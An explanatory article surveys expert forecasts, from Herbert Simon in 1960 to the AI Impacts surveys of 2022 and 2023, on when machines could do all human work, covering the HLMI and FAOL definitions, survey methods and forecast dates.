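# Expert views on whether AI and robots could substitute for all human labour

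## What it means for machines to substitute for all human labour

Machines would substitute for all human labour if artificial intelligence (AI) and robots could do every kind of work that people now do. Scientists, economists and company leaders have made predictions since 1960 about whether and when that will happen. Some predictions are single statements, while others come from polls of AI researchers or, more recently, from panels whose members answer new questions every few weeks.

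Experts' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Building machines that can do most jobs is easier than building machines that can do all of them, and people may keep doing a job after a machine becomes able to do it. Two experts who agree about the technology can therefore give very different dates, because one is estimating when machines will be able to do the work and the other when they will actually replace workers.

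### The two survey definitions

The most important definitions come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022 and 2023. One of these, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), concerns tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts also told respondents to "ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

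The other definition concerns occupations. An occupation is fully automatable once machines could do it without human help "better and more cheaply than human workers", and the same two instructions apply. Full automation of labour (FAOL) occurs "when all occupations are fully automatable". This requires only that "machines could be built to carry out the task" in every occupation, not that anyone has built them.

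"Unaided" excludes cases where a person directs an AI system and corrects its output. Software that lets one bookkeeper do the work of five has removed four jobs, but it does not meet the definition because the work still requires a bookkeeper.

If machines must do tasks "better" than "human workers", the comparison could be with the average worker or the best. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers in which one sample was given a more definite standard. Machines had to outdo "the median human paid to do that task in 2019" on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, rather than all of them. A second sample was given the AI Impacts wording. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, set the threshold at most human professions. Most definitions in this family share the abbreviation HLMI, but they describe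 different events, so their forecast dates are not directly comparable.

"Every" is the strictest word in the definition, because HLMI arrives only when machines surpass people at the last remaining task. Surpassing them at 99 tasks in 100 would not be enough. AI Impacts drew respondents' attention to this in the occupation questions by asking them to name an existing job that they expected to be among the last to be automated.

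Neither definition specifies whether the cost condition covers hardware, electricity and repairs. The condition also depends on wages, so if people accept lower pay to compete, machines have to become even cheaper to meet it.

Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, originally meant "task" so broadly that a whole occupation would count as one complicated task, according to a former AI Impacts employee writing in *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*. On that reading, HLMI implies FAOL, yet respondents have placed FAOL decades later than HLMI. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) also included physical tasks, such as folding laundry, assembling LEGO and outrunning the fastest people over five kilometres of city streets on two robotic legs.

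### Four claims, and two jobs

Discussions of machines replacing all labour conflate four claims. The most modest is that machines can do all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do through a screen, a keyboard and a telephone. The second is that machines and robots together can do all work, including physical tasks such as lifting, wiring and surgery. The third is that they can do all of it more cheaply than people, and HLMI and FAOL are claims of this kind. The fourth is that people actually stop working.

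Feasibility means that machines could do the work, and adoption means that employers use them in place of people. If employers adopted machines for all of today's jobs, people might still move into other jobs, and some economists argue that they would do so even if machines could do everything for less. The usual measure of whether people are still working is the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, point out that any forecast of AI's economic effects combines a forecast of what the systems can do with one of how they spread through the economy.

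An accountant's job shows how wide the gap can be between what machines are able to do and what they are used to do. In Britain, the *Companies Act 2006* requires a company's auditor to sign and date the audit report. If the auditor is a firm, the report must be signed by a "senior statutory auditor" in his or her own name, who must be an individual eligible for appointment as the company's auditor. According to the Act's official notes, this rule for firms comes from a European Union directive.

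If software could examine the ledgers, test the transactions, question the finance director and draft the opinion better and more cheaply than an accountant, an audit firm would still need a person to sign the opinion. The 2019 survey excluded tasks that law or culture reserves for people, so its respondents should disregard the signature. The AI Impacts wording probably leads to the same answer, since a signature that only a person may give resembles jury service, which that wording excludes. Auditing could therefore count as fully automatable even in a country where every audit still employed a person. How much work that person did would depend on how thoroughly they felt obliged to check the software's work.

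Whether a machine can substitute for a home nurse depends on its physical abilities as well as its price. Jefferson Public Radio (2025) reported that a technology company had announced a $9-an-hour AI program for work normally done by nurses paid ten times that rate. If the company is right, the program meets the cost condition for that part of nursing. The program can advise patients, but it has no body and so cannot lift them.

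Lifting is a large part of care. *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that Japanese care workers do about forty lifts a day on average. It also describes AIREC, a robot from Waseda University in Tokyo and its partners, which moved a dummy from a bed to a wheelchair in a laboratory without human help. The dummy weighed 15 kilograms, and the researchers had loosely secured its wrists and knees to make it easier to handle. The robot's shoulders are too weak to lift a person who weighs more than about 50 kilograms.

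In the summer of 2026, a stronger robot, with two arms, moved a man from a mock care bed to a chair at a contest in a Beijing care home, 北京日报 (*Beijing Daily*) reported in *人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活”* (2026). Its developer says its maximum load is 90 kilograms and calls it a prototype. ABC News, in *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), judged that home robots both helpful and lifelike were "still mostly a pipe dream", though some developers were getting closer. So home nursing remains a counterexample to the claim that machines can do all work, whatever they cost.

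The law can also limit adoption. In Oregon, a person needs a licence or certificate from the state nursing board to practise nursing, as Dietz (2025) explains in *HB 2748 Staff Measure Summary*. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2748* (2025) also bars nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from using nursing titles. The licensing rule is the greater obstacle to adoption because the ban covers only the titles. Neither rule affects whether machines are capable of doing the work.

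The nurse example is harder to judge when the patient wants a person in the room. A respondent who regards human company as an aspect of the job "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous" will set it aside and consider only the washing, lifting and medication. Another may think that company is much of what a home nurse provides, and that a machine that cannot provide it has not done the job. The two could agree about what existing robots can do and still disagree about when nursing becomes automatable.

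### How a forecast expresses a date

Forecasters seldom name a single year. They give a probability that something will have happened by a given year, and a series of such probabilities makes a curve that rises with time. If *T* is the year in which HLMI arrives, the curve is

*F*(*t*) = P(*T* ≤ *t*),

the chance that arrival comes in year *t* or earlier. The 50% date is the year at which *F* reaches one half, and the 10% date is the year at which it reaches one tenth.

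AI Impacts collected points on this curve in two ways. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability within fixed periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI and 10, 20 and 50 years for occupations. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the mismatch between 40 and 50 was a mistake in an early survey, which the team kept for consistency.

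A forecaster's 50% date is the year by which they think the event is as likely to have happened as to happen later or never. It can easily be misread as the year in which they expect the event. Two forecasters could both give 2060 as their 50% date, while one gives a 10% date of 2030 and the other gives 2055. The first thinks there is a real chance of upheaval within a few years, and the second thinks there is almost none. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, therefore advises against reducing the survey to its 50% date and recommends giving at least two points on the probability curve.

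The forecaster's assumptions also matter. An unconditional forecast allows for everything that might happen, including wars, recessions and changes of law, while a conditional forecast assumes a particular scenario. The HLMI question is conditional because respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". AI Impacts attached no such assumption to the FAOL question.

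Suppose that a forecaster gives HLMI a 60% chance by 2060 if science goes on undisturbed and 20% if it does not, and puts the risk of serious disruption at one in four. The unconditional chance is then

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.

The forecaster would answer 60% on the AI Impacts form, which includes the assumption, and 50% on a form without it, even though their views hadn't changed.

Karger and colleagues used conditional forecasts more deliberately. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, had respondents give a probability to each, and then collected economic forecasts for each scenario as well as unconditional ones. This separates disagreement about the technology from disagreement about its economic effects. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, which falls short of HLMI because HLMI covers every task. The researchers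 told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or difficulty fitting systems into workplaces could delay their use. A capability counted only if a system could deliver it as reliably as people do today and at no higher cost.

Whether machines will ever do all human work is a different question from when. Let *q* be the chance that HLMI arrives at some time, however distant, and let *G*(*t*) be the chance that it has arrived by year *t*, given that it arrives at all. Then

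*F*(*t*) = *q* × *G*(*t*).

Someone who puts *q* at 40% has no 50% date, because the curve levels off below 50%. The same person may still have a definite view of when full substitution would happen, if it ever does.

Surveys that ask for dates don't easily accommodate people who think the event will never happen. When respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", Grace and colleagues entered 100,000,000 years, and they found that the exact number made no difference to their analysis. For each person's answers, they then fitted a curve that must eventually rise to 100%. As *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* observes, this amounts to assuming that everyone thinks the event will happen eventually. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, AI Impacts had respondents assume that HLMI "will exist at some point" before asking about its consequences, so their answers to those questions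 don't show that they believe it will.

### Who counts as an expert

AI Impacts defines an expert as someone who has recently published at a leading AI conference or in a leading AI journal. These researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, so their guesses are useful. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical influences on AI's progress. Someone who publishes on machine learning also may not know much about robots, and may know even less about what a nurse does on a home visit.

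Economists know about how technologies spread and what happens to wages and employment when they do. Karger and colleagues recruited their economists mainly from people who publish on AI or on growth and technological change. Economists are better placed than AI researchers to judge whether people would stop working, but worse placed to judge whether machines will be able to do the work.

The same survey included research and engineering staff from companies that develop or apply frontier AI models. They can see their employers' unreleased work, but they also have money and careers at stake in its success. Company leaders, whose predictions get the most attention, can see more of this work and have more at stake. Policy researchers from American think tanks and research institutes follow the regulation that may hold back adoption.

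Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts. Most of those in Karger and colleagues' sample had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, and the rest had done very well in a public one. They usually have no special knowledge of AI, but they are good at weighing evidence and assigning sensible probabilities. They showed this skill on geopolitical questions that resolved soon enough to be scored. It is much harder to check whether the skill carries over to events several decades away.

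Some projects survey these groups together. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and high-performing forecasters every month. Surveys also vary widely in how long they take. AI Impacts estimated in 2022 that its questionnaire would take about fifteen minutes, while the one from Karger and colleagues, who paid their experts by the hour, took eight hours on average.

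## Predictions and surveys from 1960 to 2019

### Herbert Simon's twenty years

In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985, Herbert Simon, a social scientist and AI pioneer at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes a similar forecast from the same essay, that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations".

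Simon believed that thinking consists of manipulating symbols. Computers manipulate symbols too, so programmers could in principle make them think as people do. He expected computers to match the brain's problem-solving ability within ten years. He thought replacing people's eyes, hands and legs would take longer, which may be why he allowed twenty years for work as a whole.

Simon did not expect people to stop working when that happened. His reason was comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever is relatively better at it, even if someone else is better at everything. In his example, a computer is a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than a stenographer at taking dictation. An hour of computer time therefore saves a thousand hours of bookkeeping or a hundred hours of dictation. A company that is short of computer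 time will use it for bookkeeping, and will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers.

The example holds only while computer time is scarce. Once computers are plentiful and can take dictation for less than a stenographer's wage, the stenographer has to accept lower pay or find other work. Simon's prediction was only about ability, whereas HLMI and FAOL also require machines to be cheaper than people.

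Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, doubts that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI. In the passage around the famous sentence, Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in some manual work, operating machinery such as earth-movers, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face. He held to this view in a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966. He pointed out that unemployment was below 4% after half a century of rapid technological advance, and concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment. He was forecasting what would be technically feasible, and denied that it would put people out of work.

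The technical part of Simon's forecast was wrong. Computers in 1970 could not solve problems as people do, and machines in 1980 could not do all the work that people could. His economic forecast was more accurate. Langlois found that machines had taken over well-defined, repetitive tasks while people moved towards design, management and personal services, much as Simon had described. In a 1994 interview, Simon maintained that all his predictions had come true except the one about a computer beating the world chess champion, and that he had been wrong about that only by a factor of four.

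Some of his contemporaries were just as hopeful. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be tackling the hardest problems in science by 1978. By 1970 he had postponed his date by 16 years and was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years.

Other famous predictions from the period are less reliable as evidence. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser lists enough errors in the article to make the denial believable. He also observes that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no dates. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it, so the surviving predictions may make the field look more optimistic than it was.

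### The first polls

In the earliest known poll of experts, in 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within twenty years, 32% said between twenty and fifty years, and 42% said more than fifty. The results are usually credited to Donald Michie of the University of Edinburgh, who published them in *Nature* in 1973, but AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

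These answers were cautious for a field with a reputation for overoptimism. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of them could still be right. The fifty-year limit passed in 2022, so now only the 42% that chose more than fifty years could be.

The poll has two weaknesses as a forecast about labour. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, so their answers have no probabilities attached. The poll also asked about computers with adult human intelligence, which might still be unable to do physical work such as changing a tyre. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Michie warned that robotics looks like the simplest branch of the subject but is really the most complex. People practise moving about and handling objects for most of their waking lives, so "Every man is a Grandmaster at these tasks" and fails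 to notice how hard they are.

No one polled experts on the question again for more than thirty years. In 2006, 123 people at a conference marking fifty years of AI were asked for the earliest date when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that 41% said more than fifty years and 41% said never. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities rather than skill at one task, were far more optimistic. They gave AI a 50% chance of passing a nine-year-old's school examinations by 2030, passing the Turing test (conversing convincingly as a person) by 2040, and producing research worthy of a Nobel prize by 2045.

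The difference between those two conferences is probably due more to who attended than to anything that happened in AI between 2006 and 2009. The AGI enthusiasts had chosen a field devoted to building general intelligence, and they probably wouldn't have done so if they thought it impossible. The same enthusiasts also gave three dates that differ by up to fifteen years, because each date was for a different standard of achievement.

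Researchers had meanwhile begun to collect old predictions and check them. Müller and Bostrom cite a 2014 study by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh as evidence that predictions about AI are often inaccurate. They add that people tend to predict advances about 25 years ahead, regardless of when they make the prediction. Simon's twenty years and Good's sixteen and twenty-four fit this pattern, but the answers from 1972 fit it less well because the largest group of respondents put human-level machines more than 50 years away.

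It is difficult to tell from published predictions whether forecasters in general tended to say "in 25 years". If they did, their dates carried no information about progress. Muehlhauser examined 65 predictions collected by contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Only three were made between 1971 and 1992. Muehlhauser declined to draw strong conclusions from patterns in such a sample, and a search through other social circles might well have found different dates.

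### Müller and Bostrom's poll, and Walsh's objection

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both philosophers at Oxford, tried to improve on earlier work by sending one short questionnaire to several groups in 2012 and 2013. They were the first to use the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), and their definition was much easier to meet than the one AI Impacts later used. Their HLMI could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". It did not have to be cheaper or better than a person, or able to do everything. They later thought they should have said whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

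They approached four groups:

- people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki in 2011, of whom 43 out of 88 replied;
- people who had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012, of whom 72 out of 111 replied;
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, of whom 26 out of about 250 replied;
- the hundred most cited living authors in AI, of whom 29 replied.

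Müller and Bostrom's survey received replies from 170 of 549 people, or 31%. Assuming that science continued without major disruption, the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The means were much later, at 2036, 2081 and 2183, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very distant answers raised the means. Respondents could also tick "never", and 28 did so for the 90% date. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages, which makes the dates somewhat earlier than if "never" had counted as later than any year.

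Few respondents seem to have considered physical work the obstacle. When asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 48% chose cognitive science and only 4% chose robotics, even though many professions at the time involved manual work.

The result could be skewed if sceptics were less likely to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI's ambitions since the 1960s and whose early criticisms Muehlhauser considers largely correct, refused, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 others who had not replied, to check for this bias. Three answered, and they showed no sign of expecting HLMI later than the rest, but three people are too few to rule it out.

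Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at UNSW Sydney, raised a different objection in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. He pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while 72 came from the AGI conferences. AGI researchers were likely to expect HLMI early. They had also been the most willing to reply, so the survey overrepresented their views.

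Müller and Bostrom's own figures partly support this. The AGI group's median 50% date was 2040, and the other three groups' dates were 2048, 2050 and 2050. Leaving out the AGI researchers would therefore have moved the result by about ten years.

Early in 2017 Walsh put the same definition to a much larger sample. It consisted of 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of an article on the news site The Conversation about a computer that had beaten top poker players. The readers were mostly educated and fairly young, and presumably few were experts. Their median dates were

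| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The experts' 90% dates are rough because the last year on the form was 2100, followed only by "after 2100" and "never". The 50% dates are more informative. Walsh used the same definition as Müller and Bostrom, but compared with their 2012–13 respondents, his AI experts gave a date 21 years later and his robotics experts gave one 25 years later. Müller and Bostrom's respondents answered much as Walsh's newspaper readers did.

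Walsh also asked all respondents whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation within two decades. On average, the robotics experts put 29 of them at risk, the AI experts 31 and the non-experts between 36 and 37. Respondents who expected HLMI later also tended to put fewer occupations at risk. Answering the HLMI question after classifying all 70 occupations, from the easiest to classify to the hardest, may have made respondents think harder about what "most human professions" involves. The question order cannot explain the gap between experts and non-experts, because both groups answered the same questions in the same order.

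Experts were more cautious about a harder standard, although the comparison is loose. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when "superintelligence" would arrive, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to Walsh, 80 of the 193 Fellows replied. None said within ten years, 7.5% said ten to 25 years, 67.5% said more than 25, and 25% said never. Etzioni's categories are too broad to give a 50% date, and the last two could include both mild doubters and people who thought the whole idea absurd.

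### The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

AI Impacts surveyed researchers on the question in the spring of 2016, in the first ESPAI. It contacted everyone who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 people contacted replied, a response rate of 21%. To avoid attracting only people with strong views, the researchers kept the survey to about twelve minutes and did not mention its subject in the invitation.

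AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) explains that the team defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, partly because it feared that earlier respondents had pictured a fairly low level of performance. A randomly chosen part of the sample answered questions about occupations instead of HLMI, ending with the full automation of labour (FAOL).

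The aggregate forecasts were

| Event | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 9 years (2025) | 45 years (2061) |
| FAOL | 20 years (2036) | 122 years (2138) |

The 50% date for full automation of labour (FAOL) was 77 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This was the first survey to include both questions. AI Impacts also found a later date for FAOL in 2022 and 2023.

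An aggregate forecast is an average of probabilities, and it can differ a good deal from what a typical respondent thinks. Grace and colleagues first fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers. If *F*₁, *F*₂, …, *F*ₙ are the curves of *n* respondents, the aggregate curve is

*A*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*.

Suppose that one researcher in ten is certain HLMI will arrive within nine years and the other nine are certain it will not. The aggregate forecast then gives a 10% chance of arrival by that date, although nobody holds that view. The real answers were less extreme but showed the same effect. The aggregate forecast reached 10% after nine years, but when researchers were asked how long it would take for the chance to reach 10%, their median answer was fifteen years.

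The median answers also depended on whether respondents had to supply years or probabilities. AI Impacts gives these medians:

| Event | Years until a 10% / 50% / 90% chance | Chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do a truck driver's job | 5 / 10 / 20 | 50% / 75% / 95% |
| A retail salesperson's job | 5 / 13.5 / 20 | 30% / 60% / 91.5% |
| A surgeon's job | 10 / 30 / 50 | 5% / 20% / 50% |
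| An AI researcher's job | 25 / 50 / 100 | 0% / 1% / 10% |
| FAOL | 50 / 90 / 200 | 0% / 0.01% / 3% |
| HLMI | 15 / 40 / 100 | 1% / 10% / 30% (within 40 years) |

Researchers asked to name a year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave it a 50% chance within 40 years, while those asked for its probability within 40 years said 30%. This is a framing effect, because the event was the same and only the question format differed. Grace and colleagues had no evidence about which format produces better forecasts, so they averaged the results.

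Respondents also expected their own job to be automated after HLMI. They gave machines a 50% chance of doing an AI researcher's work within 50 years, but a 50% chance of doing every task, including AI research, within 40 years.

Forecasts varied with where respondents had been undergraduates. In aggregate, those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave it a 50% chance within 74 years. For FAOL, the medians were about 104 and 169 years. Neither seniority nor number of citations predicted a respondent's forecast, which is mildly reassuring because the four in five researchers who did not reply were on average somewhat more senior and more cited than those who did.

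Few respondents knew how divided they were about when HLMI would arrive. More than half of those who answered a question about this thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher.

Walsh's results suggest that the stricter definition in the 2016 survey does not explain why its date was 2061 rather than Müller and Bostrom's 2040. Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's easier definition, machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person, and his AI experts also gave 2061. The machine learning researchers in the 2016 survey gave that date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply, which should come later, perhaps much later. Grace and colleagues mistakenly describe Walsh's HLMI question as "almost identical to ours" and take the closeness of the dates as a sign that their conclusions are robust. Either the two groups differed in outlook by just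 enough to cancel out the difference in wording, or respondents paid little attention to the wording and answered a vaguer question about machines as capable as people.

The Centre for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, which reports a survey of the American public, gives further evidence for the second explanation. The researchers doubted that definitions could explain why the survey's dates differed from those in other surveys, because the gaps seemed too large to have come from differences in wording.

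### Ninety per cent of tasks, or ninety-nine

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) gave every respondent several thresholds. People pay more attention to a definition when they can compare it with another. In the summer of 2018, the researchers approached people at random at two large AI conferences in Stockholm and a smaller one on human-level AI in Prague. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete replies.

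The survey used the term "human tasks" rather than terms such as AGI and HLMI, and defined it as all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do. An AI system might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. The median respondent thought that AI could feasibly do 21.5% of human tasks already, rising to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. People were still doing most of that first 21.5% themselves, so the figure is a poor guide to adoption.

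The respondents then gave dates for five scenarios. In some, a collection of narrow systems, each built for its own purpose, would together do a given share of tasks at least as well as a typical human. In others a single broadly capable system would do them. The median answers, in years from 2018, were

| Share of paid tasks | Kind of system | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
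| 50% | Narrow | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% | Narrow | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | Broad | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% | Narrow | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% | Broad | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Narrow systems had a forecast 50% chance of being able to do 90% of tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50 years. Requiring one system to do all of these tasks added seven and a half years at the 90% threshold and nothing at 99%.

A little arithmetic shows why the word "every" can have such a large effect on a date. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of paid tasks that machines still cannot do *t* years after 2018. The 50% dates for narrow systems put *r* at 10% after 25 years and at 1% after 50, so the remainder shrinks by a factor of ten every 25 years. A formula with that property is

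*r*(*t*) = 10^(−*t*/25).

For ten years ahead, the formula gives a remainder of 40%, which matches the respondents' separate estimate that machines would be able to do 60% of tasks by then. It wrongly implies that machines could do nothing in 2018, and none of the researchers proposed it. But if progress followed such a path, *r* would never reach zero, and a forecast date for 100% of tasks would depend entirely on how small a remainder the forecaster was willing to ignore.

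Fifteen of the 164 respondents put at least one scenario more than 5,000 years away, which the researchers counted as "never". All fifteen did so for both of the 99% scenarios, but only six did so for narrow systems doing 90% of tasks.

Walsh's point about samples also applies here. Respondents at the Prague conference, which included that year's AGI conference, gave earlier dates than those in Stockholm and were more certain of them. The Prague respondents made up more than a quarter of the complete replies.

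### The 2019 survey and its returning respondents

In late 2019 Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the 2016 survey, and several colleagues surveyed a new set of machine learning researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that they contacted 2,652 authors from the same two conferences and received 524 replies, 296 of which they could use for forecasts. The survey used the looser 90% standard, which did not require machines to be cheaper than people. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would meet this standard by 2060.

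To compare this with 2016, Zhang's team had to reanalyse the older data because they had changed how they combined forecasts. Each person's fitted curve has two parameters, shape and scale. The team took the median of each parameter across all respondents and drew a single curve from the two medians, instead of averaging the curves. Extreme answers affect this method less. It moved the 50% date from the 2016 data from 2061 to 2058.

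The 2019 survey used an easier definition than the 2016 survey, but its date was two years later, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Gruetzemacher's respondents had expected a gap of 25 years between AI being able to do 90% of tasks and 99%. If the 2019 researchers had shared that view and the outlook of 2016, the easier definition should have made their date decades earlier. Perhaps they had become more pessimistic. More probably, people who see only one definition adjust their answers to it less carefully than people who see several.

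The 2060 date is also later than the one Gruetzemacher and colleagues found for nearly the same event. Their respondents gave narrow systems an even chance of doing 90% of paid tasks by about 2043. The form of the question may explain part of the difference. Gruetzemacher's team asked everyone to give years for set probabilities, while Zhang's team asked some respondents for years and others for probabilities by set years. In Zhang's 2019 survey, asking for years produced timelines 57% shorter than asking for probabilities, after adjusting for differences between respondents.

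Zhang and colleagues were also the first to survey the same people a second time. They wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016 and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. This group received the strict 2016 definition again, so neither the wording nor the membership had changed. Their 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076.

That shift, if real, added fourteen years to the forecast in a little over three years. But with only 49 people, the change was not statistically significant and could have been due to chance. The people who replied again were also not quite typical, since only 14% of them had been undergraduates in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply again.

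Between 2016 and 2019, researchers' forecast for machines that could do nearly all human work hardly changed, but their forecasts for several specific achievements moved earlier. In 2016 they gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. In 2019 the new respondents put that date at 2034. They also gave earlier dates for composing a Top 40 song and for assembling any LEGO set from its instructions. Zhang's team suggest that the change in the bestseller forecast may reflect recent advances in language models, which learn to produce text from large amounts of writing.

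## The 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions as in 2016. In October 2025 Katja Grace said the 2024 results were "coming soon", and AI Impacts has since published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle describes the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". "Sooner" suggests that researchers had moved their forecasts earlier again, but AI Impacts' short announcement does not give the new dates. AI Impacts also calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, which is puzzling because the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

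### Invitations, payments and random questions

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It invited only a random half of them because it was sharing its list of addresses with another survey. Of those invited, 17% replied, or 738 people.

For the October 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues added three more conferences and a journal, and tried to contact everyone who had published in these venues the previous year. They found email addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 people, but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work. Of the remaining 18,459 researchers, 2,778 (15%) took part.

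To test whether payment would raise the response rate, the team first offered about a thousand researchers $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and offered another thousand nothing. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including those it had first offered nothing. It also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. The questionnaire took a median of about 16 minutes.

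As in 2016, the invitation was vague, giving the subject only as "the future of AI progress". But it linked to earlier surveys and named some of the researchers and their institutions, so recipients could have found out more.

To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts gave each respondent a random selection of the questions. In 2023 it obtained 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Because of this random assignment, the two groups should have held similar opinions, so a large gap between the dates they forecast is far more likely to come from the questions than from the people.

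About 200 respondents gave probabilities that fell over time, such as a 40% chance that machines could do something within ten years and a 30% chance within twenty. These answers were inconsistent, since anything that happens within ten years has also happened within twenty, so the team discarded them.

### The dates for HLMI and FAOL

The aggregate forecasts were

| Event | Survey | Usable answers | 10% chance | 50% chance |
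|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 |
| HLMI | 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| FAOL | 2022 | 202 | 2050 | 2164 |
| FAOL | 2023 | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

In a little over a year, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the one for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. In the previous six years, the HLMI date had moved only from 2061 to 2060.

The forecast date for HLMI changed little between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the expected wait became shorter. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) first reported the 2022 survey's date as 2059, which small corrections to the code and data later changed to 2060. Grace pointed out that 2059 was 37 years away, whereas respondents in 2016 had put HLMI 45 years away. By 2023 the wait had fallen to 24 years. The wait for FAOL rose from 122 years in 2016 to 142 in 2022, then fell to 93 in 2023.

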